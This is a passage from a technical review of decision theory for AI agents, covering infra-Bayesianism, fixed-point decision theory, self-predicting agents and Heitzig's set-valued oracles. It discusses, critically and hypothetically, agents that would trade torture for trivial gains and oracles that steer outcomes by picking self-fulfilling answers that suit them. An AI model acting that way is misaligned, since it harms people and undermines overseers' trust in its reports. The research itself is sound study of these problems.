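We can put the utilities −10, 0 and 10 at 0, 0.4 and 0.8 on the usual scale. If an infra-Bayesian agent's set contains a distribution in which it certainly crosses safely and one in which it certainly stays, crossing scores 0.8 and staying scores 0.4. The agent crosses because crossing leads to a better outcome, so the troll has no reason to act. It still crosses if it also gives a probability below one half to a hypothesis in which crossing is fatal. Demski thought a probabilistic agent should be able to weigh risks in this way.

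But the agent avoids the argument's conclusion only because the theory doesn't require its beliefs to follow what it can prove. If it had to accept the troll proof, it would have to discard the distribution in which it crosses safely, and it wouldn't cross. Requiring its beliefs to follow its proofs would make them better by the usual standards but make its decisions much worse. Demski had already considered letting an agent's beliefs follow logic less strictly, and he found this worryingly unprincipled.

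Kosoy asked him for an example in which an infra-Bayesian agent would do badly because it doesn't respect logic in this sense. He had none and didn't claim that one existed. He thought it quite plausible that such an agent would learn to cross the bridge by discarding the hypotheses under which it shouldn't cross. But he objected that this wouldn't explain how an agent that does reason logically ought to think about crossing. Kosoy suggested studying the problem with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, but didn't know what would come of it.

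Demski's own proposal is to have the agent learn its counterfactual expectations from experience instead of deducing them. These would match its conditional expectations in reality but could differ from them under a supposition. In step 2, the agent supposes that there is a proof that crossing yields −10. If its counterfactual expectation for crossing can still be 10 under that supposition, it may have crossed for a good reason, and the rest of the argument fails. Then there is no proof, and the two kinds of expectation never differ in reality.

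One reader worried about how an agent willing to disregard a proof would behave in other situations. Demski replied that the agent would never encounter the proof, and that some sacrifice of this kind seems necessary to cross the bridge. He had not yet built an agent that works this way.

### The price of assuming the worst

The most sustained criticism of the theory comes from David Matolcsi, a mathematician who spent three months studying it with Kosoy's help. His *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that the general guarantees anyone can currently prove for infra-Bayesian learners are "pretty weak", though he finds it plausible that the theory brings the question closer to an answer. In a less technical review, he praised its treatment of Newcomb-like problems but found a great many definitions and few results. He advised newcomers to try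 solving the problems their own way before learning the formalism.

He also doubts that a theory of ideal agents will help control real AI systems, which he expects to be a jumble of heuristics. He says a better mathematical account of rational choice would not have helped British generals predict what Napoleon would do. Kosoy thinks real agents may approximate the ideal well enough for the theory to be informative.

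Matolcsi's most serious objection is to infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory in which utility depends on which computations the universe runs. The agent in this extension can't give any computation a negative value. It would agree to torture people for eons in return for an ice cream, because it gives the ice cream a positive value and the torture a value of zero. People who work on the theory call this restriction the monotonicity principle, and Kosoy agrees that it is a serious problem.

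Matolcsi argues that ordinary infra-Bayesianism reaches the same conclusion if we also assume that the badness of many identical copies of an experience grows more slowly than their number. He finds this natural, since running a simulation of someone's suffering on two computers doesn't seem twice as bad as running it on one. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about whatever it has no information on, such as the insides of quarks. It therefore plans as though quarks already contain vast numbers of copies of every possible torment, including the one it is considering adding. If badness grows with the square root of the number of copies and there are already a trillion, one more adds only about 0.0000005 to a total badness of a million. The agent makes no such assumption about ice creams, because extra ice creams would be good, so it judges that the child's ice cream outweighs the torture.

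The asymmetry comes from assuming the worst, because an agent that merely expected a large universe to contain copies of everything would discount both in the same way.

Kosoy has suggested that the consequences might be milder than they sound. If the universe is finite, an agent that fills part of it with suffering gives up the chance to fill that part with happiness, which it does value. Matolcsi still worries that such an agent might put everyone on Earth to forced labour if this let it reach distant galaxies slightly sooner. He could avoid the argument by giving up the assumption about copies, but infra-Bayesian physicalism relies on a strong version of that assumption.

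A reader of his argument proposed changing what the agent is pessimistic about, by imagining an opponent who pushes everything towards the state that complete randomness would produce instead of towards the worst state. The random state would have a utility of zero. Random interference makes most things worse, because most of what we care about is already in better order than chance would produce, but it would improve a minefield or the score of someone deliberately choosing wrong answers on a multiple-choice test. The reader said he didn't know how this change would affect the theory's proofs.

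The trouble comes from parts of the universe that the agent knows nothing about, not from its uncertainty about its own action. An agent could be completely uncertain about what it will do and still have quite definite beliefs about everything else. When its set contains one distribution for each action, as with the two bills, pessimism has almost no effect on its choice, and the best-case agent described earlier would choose the same action.

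Someone who accepts Matolcsi's criticism could therefore keep a separate distribution for each action and give up worst-case reasoning about the rest of the world. But this would leave little of infra-Bayesianism, because the agent would have a list of what each action leads to, which is the first-person hypothesis that the recipe started from.

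## Learning agents, self-predicting agents and set-valued forecasts, 2023 to 2026

An agent whose designer doesn't supply such a list has to learn what its actions lead to. This seems hard for an agent that assumes the worst, because past results are weak evidence about future ones if nature may do anything within wide limits. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy has the agent learn those limits.

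### Learning against an adversary

Her version of the bandit problem is a game between a learner and nature. Nature first picks a hypothesis from a list the learner knows, but doesn't reveal its choice. The hypothesis assigns each arm (option) a credal set of distributions over outcomes. In every round, the learner picks an arm, then nature picks any distribution from that arm's set, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it and collects a reward. Nature remembers all earlier rounds and may choose a different distribution each time.

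The learner's regret measures how far it falls short of what it could have guaranteed itself had it known the hypothesis. If V is the worst-case expected reward of the best arm, then

regret after T rounds = T × V − expected total reward

Suppose arm 1 pays $1 with a probability that nature can set anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and arm 2 pays $1 with a probability from 0.4 to 0.8. Arm 2 has the better worst case, so V is 0.4. A learner that earns $40 in 100 rounds has no regret, even if arm 1 would have paid 70% of the time.

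This standard is more lenient than the usual one for adversarial bandits, which compares the learner with the best fixed arm in hindsight. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) don't adopt a standard of that kind because, in some tasks with several steps, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps, whatever the learner does. Meeting the lenient standard still requires learning. If nature in fact keeps arm 2 between 0.7 and 0.8, and the list includes a hypothesis with those narrower limits, a learner with low regret on every hypothesis must eventually earn about 0.7 a round.

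For a broad class of problems in which the limits are linear constraints, Kosoy's learner has regret that grows like √T over T rounds, so its average shortfall per round shrinks as T grows. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to much more general hypotheses and reduced the bound's dependence on the dimension Z of the hypothesis class from Z² to Z. For tasks with several steps, they improved the bound's growth from T^(2/3) to √T. However, their algorithm may take impractically long to run.

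*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) identifies a special case in which a fast algorithm achieves √T regret, up to logarithmic factors. It also shows that several small generalizations of this case are NP-hard, so they probably have no fast algorithm.

A simpler version of their algorithm, with regret of about T^(2/3), shows how a cautious agent can explore. The learner keeps a region containing the pairs of arm and average outcome that it currently thinks nature can produce. The region starts small and contains few bad outcomes, so the learner's worst cases are optimistic. The learner picks the arm with the best worst case, or any arm with no outcomes in the region, and plays it for a block of rounds. If the average outcome falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it. The learner may never discover every outcome nature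 could produce, but it doesn't need to prepare for those that never occur.

None of these learners assigns a probability to its own action, because each hypothesis maps each arm directly to a set of outcomes, as a first-person hypothesis does. The regret bound also rules out a permanent self-fulfilling prophecy. On the earlier scale, an agent that takes the five forever when the ten is good loses 0.25 a round, so its regret after T rounds is 0.25T, which eventually exceeds any constant multiple of √T.

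This protection requires many rounds under the same limits, so it doesn't cover a first mistake that ruins everything afterwards. It can cover some cases with predictors, because Appel and Kosoy allow an arm to be a whole policy for an episode. A hypothesis can then specify what happens to an agent whose policy a predictor has read.

Brittany Gelb's expositions made this material easier to learn. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb 2025) begins with the problem of agents whose hypotheses are all false. It opens the series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which defines regret and learnability first for ordinary reinforcement learning and then for credal sets. A class of hypotheses is learnable if there is one agent whose long-run regret per round goes to zero whichever hypothesis is true. Diffractor and Vanessa now send newcomers to Gelb's work instead of their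 own 2020 sequence, whose notation they call obsolete.

### The first experiments

Aryal and colleagues tried their program on four small problems. In ordinary two-armed bandits, they compared an infra-Bayesian agent given a single a-measure with a Bayesian agent that had the same hypotheses. The two agents behaved identically, as expected.

The second problem was the pair of arms with limits of 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled arm 2. At worst, arm 1 would have yielded 0.7 while arm 2 yielded 0.4, a loss of 0.3 a round. A Bayesian agent certain that arm 1 was better could lose up to 0.5 a round. The comparison favours the infra-Bayesian agent, because each rival agent was certain of one extreme combination of values within the limits. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pull arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent learns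 nothing in this problem, since it already knows the limits and treats everything within them as unpredictable.

Only their version of Newcomb's problem has an environment that depends on a prediction of what the agent will do. The visible box holds $1, and the closed box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take it alone. The agent chooses a probability p of taking only the closed box. A predictor with accuracy α reads p and predicts that choice with probability

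q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

The agent then expects 10q + (1 − p) dollars. Raising p from 0 to 1 changes this by 10(2α − 1) − 1, which is positive when the accuracy α is above 0.55. The program took only the closed box when α was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below, which is the best policy in each case.

This shows that the program can handle such a problem, but it is a weak test of the theory. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. They compared it with causal and evidential decision theory without running a rival agent, and evidential decision theory would also take only the closed box. The program calculates a separate value for each policy from the start and never updates on its own action, so the experiment doesn't test whether complete uncertainty over that action helps.

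The last problem, a bandit with a trap, does involve learning. One arm pays $1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better-paying arm also has some chance of costing $1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is better but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents in the table assign a probability to that too, and always take the arm with the higher expected reward.

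| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent matches a Bayesian agent with the right prior and does far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Thompson sampling, a common way to make a Bayesian agent explore, barely helps the agent with the wrong prior, which still has a median regret of 595.2. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution leads to a regret of 39.6. The arms differ by 0.4 a round, so this equals the loss from pulling the worse arm 99 times.

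This uncertainty looks misplaced under Kosoy's principle that an agent should assume the worst only about what it can't know, because an agent can learn whether it is in a risky world. The experiment measures how much pessimism about the world hurts and helps the agent. No published experiment has isolated pessimism about one's own action.

### Choosing a belief that makes itself true

In 2023, Demski took the opposite approach with fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), which grew out of ideas from Garrabrant, Eisenstat and others. FixDT has the agent choose among self-fulfilling prophecies instead of protecting it from them.

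In FixDT, an agent's basic belief is a function b from probability distributions to probability distributions. If the agent were to adopt the distribution p, then b(p) is what it thinks would really happen. If the agent thinks its opinions don't affect the world, b is constant. The agent must adopt a fixed point, a distribution with b(p) = p, so that its belief remains correct once it holds it. If b is continuous, at least one fixed point exists by a standard theorem. The agent picks the fixed point with the highest expected utility.

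Actions need no separate treatment, because a designer can wire a robot's motor to the robot's own forecast of what the motor will do. In the choice between the two bills, let q be the agent's probability of taking the ten, and suppose its hand then takes the ten with probability

b(q) = 3q² − 2q³

This function has fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1, which are worth $5, $7.50 and $10. The agent therefore becomes certain that it will take the $10, and then takes it.

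FixDT therefore has a good way to evaluate an action that the agent won't take. It looks at the result under another consistent belief, in which the agent does take the action, instead of conditioning a confident forecast on something that forecast makes improbable. A set with one distribution for each action does much the same for an infra-Bayesian agent, but that agent keeps the whole set, while FixDT ends with a single forecast that is also accurate. The difficulty about encoding remains, since someone has to decide whether an agent that believes "I will go right" goes right on purpose or because of a cosmic ray.

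Demski's main worry is that the agent may be unable to learn the function b. Suppose it gives equal weight to the true function and to a false one, q/2, which pulls every forecast halfway towards zero. Its overall belief is the average

½(3q² − 2q³) + ½(q/2)

and the only fixed point of this is 0. The agent has to believe that it will take the five, so it does. Both functions predicted exactly that, so the false one loses no credibility and the agent stays where it is. The self-fulfilling prophecy has returned, one level up. A fixed point at which the agent probably takes the ten appears only when the true function has at least 80% of the weight.

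Once such a fixed point exists, the agent can learn. With 90% of the weight on the true function, the best fixed point is a forecast of about 0.936, but the hand then takes the ten about 98.8% of the time. The true function pushed the forecast up and the false one pushed it down, so the results favour the true one. This works because 1 is an attractive fixed point of the true function, meaning that the function moves nearby forecasts closer to it. The fixed point at 0.5 is repulsive, because a forecast of 0.6 leads to a frequency of 0.648, which is further away. Demski expects agents to be able to learn attractive fixed points but not repulsive ones, which he finds disappointing because the attractive ones can be terrible and the repulsive ones wonderful.

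One reader saw nothing wrong with using only the attractive fixed points, and described an agent that watches two switches, one that it controls and one that a fair coin controls, and works out which is which from the record. Another reader compared the fixed points an agent misses to the possibility that doing a handstand with a burning banknote between one's toes would create utopia, which nobody will find out either. This comparison seems to understate FixDT's failure in the case of the two bills, where the agent misses an available option with an obvious value.

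Demski also considered building a hand biased towards whichever action the agent's beliefs favour, which would make good actions attractive. But the hand would then make part of the decision, and the stronger its bias, the closer the design would be to ordinary decision theory.

### Agents that predict themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) give an agent a single probability distribution over its own actions and everything else. Each hypothesis is a "universe", which describes both what the agent does and what it observes. The agent updates on its actions as well as its observations, so its actions can be evidence about other agents that resemble it. It evaluates each action by conditioning on it, as EDT does.

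This fails when an action has probability zero, so they require a "grain of uncertainty", which means that every possible history must have positive probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to ensure this.

It removes the division by zero but not the cosmic ray problem. Suppose an agent gives weight 0.999 to a universe in which it takes the five and gets $5, and 0.001 to a random universe, in which it is equally likely to take either bill and equally likely to get $0, $1, $5 or $10. The agent could take the ten only in the random universe, so the ten has an expected payoff of $4, and the agent takes the five. Adding a third universe, in which the agent takes the ten on purpose and gets $10, would reverse the choice if its weight were above about 0.0001.

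Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent of this kind can start taking an action it has never taken, without forced exploration. Two identical agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection), and each cares only about the current round. Each agent initially assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy of itself, and the remaining probability to the other being an independent draw from a known range of policies.

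Suppose α is 0.3, and that a policy drawn from this range defects in the first round with probability one half and in the first two rounds with probability one quarter. Cooperating pays better only if the agent thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy, so both begin by defecting. But two copies always act alike, while two independent players would often differ. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other player is a copy is

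α / (α + (1 − α)mₖ)

where mₖ is the probability that a policy from the range defects k times in a row. This gives 0.46 after one round and 0.63 after two, so both agents cooperate in the third round and from then on. Neither had ever tried cooperating. Their own record of defection raised the value of cooperating, because it was evidence that they were alike. If α is too low, they defect forever, and their beliefs are consistent with that as well.

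In the long run, the agent's forecasts of itself become accurate if its hypotheses include the true universe. The probability of an action it never takes may then fall to zero, which brings back the original difficulty. Meulemans and colleagues define the agent's beliefs about such an action with a "conditional completion". They take a sequence of beliefs that give every history a positive probability and approach the agent's final belief, and use the limit of their conditional probabilities. Suppose each belief in the sequence gives mutual cooperation probability 1 − ε and nearly all of the remaining ε to mutual defection. Conditional on defecting, the agent then expects the other player to defect, however small ε becomes. Defecting is worth 1 and cooperating 2, so the agent cooperates.

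In 2018, Taylor used a limit of this kind to define beliefs about untaken actions, but she accepted only arrangements whose answers were accurate on the way to the limit. A conditional completion doesn't require that accuracy. If the agent also has to predict its own rewards, it could become increasingly certain that it will take the five while believing that the ten nearly always pays nothing. In the limit, it would value the ten at nothing.

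Meulemans and colleagues describe this danger for ordinary agents, which don't include themselves in their hypotheses. Such an agent may hold a dogmatic belief that any change of policy would bring disaster, and so never test it. In the simpler case of repeated games with known payoffs, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had shown that wrong beliefs about untaken actions do little harm, because the players still end up close to some Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. This protection disappears when players must also learn their payoffs, as Kalai and Lehrer later showed, and self-prediction doesn't restore it.

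### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecaster can face the same kind of choice as a FixDT agent. Demski's example is a news network whose reports about bank runs help cause them. The network publishes only forecasts that will still be accurate after people have read them, and if several forecasts meet that condition, it picks the one that predicts the fewest runs.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, doesn't want an AI system to be free to choose among self-fulfilling answers. Some researchers hope to make AI safer by building oracles, systems that answer questions but pursue no goals. If several answers would each come true once announced, an oracle that picks one influences what happens, and it could learn to pick the answers whose outcomes suit it. One proposed remedy is for the oracle to predict what would happen if nobody read its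 answer. Heitzig objects that somebody does read it, so the prediction describes a situation that doesn't occur.

Heitzig's example is a founder who asks the oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also hear the answer, which will affect how hard everyone works and how much money the startup raises. If the oracle announces 0.1 or 0.9, the probability of success becomes the number announced. An answer of 0.8 is also self-fulfilling but unstable, because any small departure from it grows. The founder's question gives no reason to prefer one of these answers over the others, so Heitzig has the oracle report a set of probabilities.

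He then needs a condition for a set to be self-consistent. Let f(C) be the probability of success if the oracle announces the set C. The obvious condition is that f(C) belongs to C. Ideally the oracle would report the smallest set that meets this condition, but no smallest set exists. The set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both meet it. A smallest set would have to lie inside both, so it would have to be empty, and the empty set can't meet the condition because no probability belongs to it. The oracle would therefore still have to choose among the sets that do. The full interval from 0 to 1 always meets the condition, but it gives the founder no information.

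Heitzig's stronger condition takes account of how people use a set. Someone who hears C may settle on a narrower set C′ inside it and act on that. The set should contain every result that such a reading could produce, and nothing else:

C = { f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C }

Enlarging C only adds readings, so the collection of results on the right never shrinks. A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that an operation of this kind has a smallest fixed point, and Heitzig's oracle reports that set. To build it, the oracle can start with the empty set, which stands for declining to answer, and add the probability of success in that case. It then adds the results of announcing each subset of what it has so far, and repeats this step.

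In Heitzig's numerical version, the founder's probability of success without any answer is 0.4. Announcing 0.4 lowers it to 0.31, announcing 0.31 lowers it to about 0.23, and so on down towards 0.1. The final set contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered points up to 0.40. It omits 0.8 and 0.9 because the process starts below the tipping point at 0.8 and never crosses it.

Suppose that the oracle may report only intervals, that a higher announcement never lowers the probability of success, and that announcing a range never produces a result outside those produced by announcing its members. The answer then runs from the probability without an answer to the stable value that repeated announcements lead to, which here would be from 0.1 to 0.4. Heitzig also offers a variant that has to include every single-number answer that would come true, which for the founder gives the interval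 from 0.1 to 0.9.

Heitzig acknowledges that someone still has to choose between these versions. His purpose only requires that a person fix the rule in advance, so that the oracle has nothing left to decide. However, this neutrality may reduce the founder's chance of success. In his model, her probability of success is about 0.41 if the oracle announces "0.1 to 0.9", compared with 0.9 if it announces "0.9".

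Heitzig uses a set to take a choice away from the system that reports it, which is nearly the reverse of the infra-Bayesian reason. Kosoy and Appel use a set so that an agent can choose well. Their agent compares its actions by their worst cases and then picks one. Heitzig's oracle has no preferences and needs no worst case.

Heitzig doesn't discuss applying his construction to an infra-Bayesian agent's belief about itself, but the earlier numbers are enough to work out this case. Launching nuclear weapons is worth 0 and refraining 0.9, and the set now contains probabilities of launching. With no belief, the agent has no reason to prefer either action. If it refrains, the first member of the set is 0. An agent certain that it won't launch scores launching at 1 and refraining at 0.9, so it launches, which adds 1 to the set. If it launches at the start instead, the first member is 1. An agent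 certain that it will launch scores launching at 0 and refraining at 1, so it refrains, which adds 0.

Either way, the smallest interval that the construction allows is the whole range from 0 to 1, which is complete uncertainty over the action. This supports Kosoy and Appel's claim that an agent which defies its own forecasts should treat itself as an opponent it can't predict. It also confirms how much that claim depends on the 1-update. An EDT agent that thinks the ten-dollar bill is worthless takes the five when it has no forecast. It still takes the five after becoming certain that it will, so the construction stops at a single point and the agent remains stuck taking the five.

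Heitzig's method also needs an estimate of what would happen after every answer the oracle might give. Only the outcome of the answer it announces can be observed, and Heitzig lists estimating the outcomes of the other answers as an open problem.
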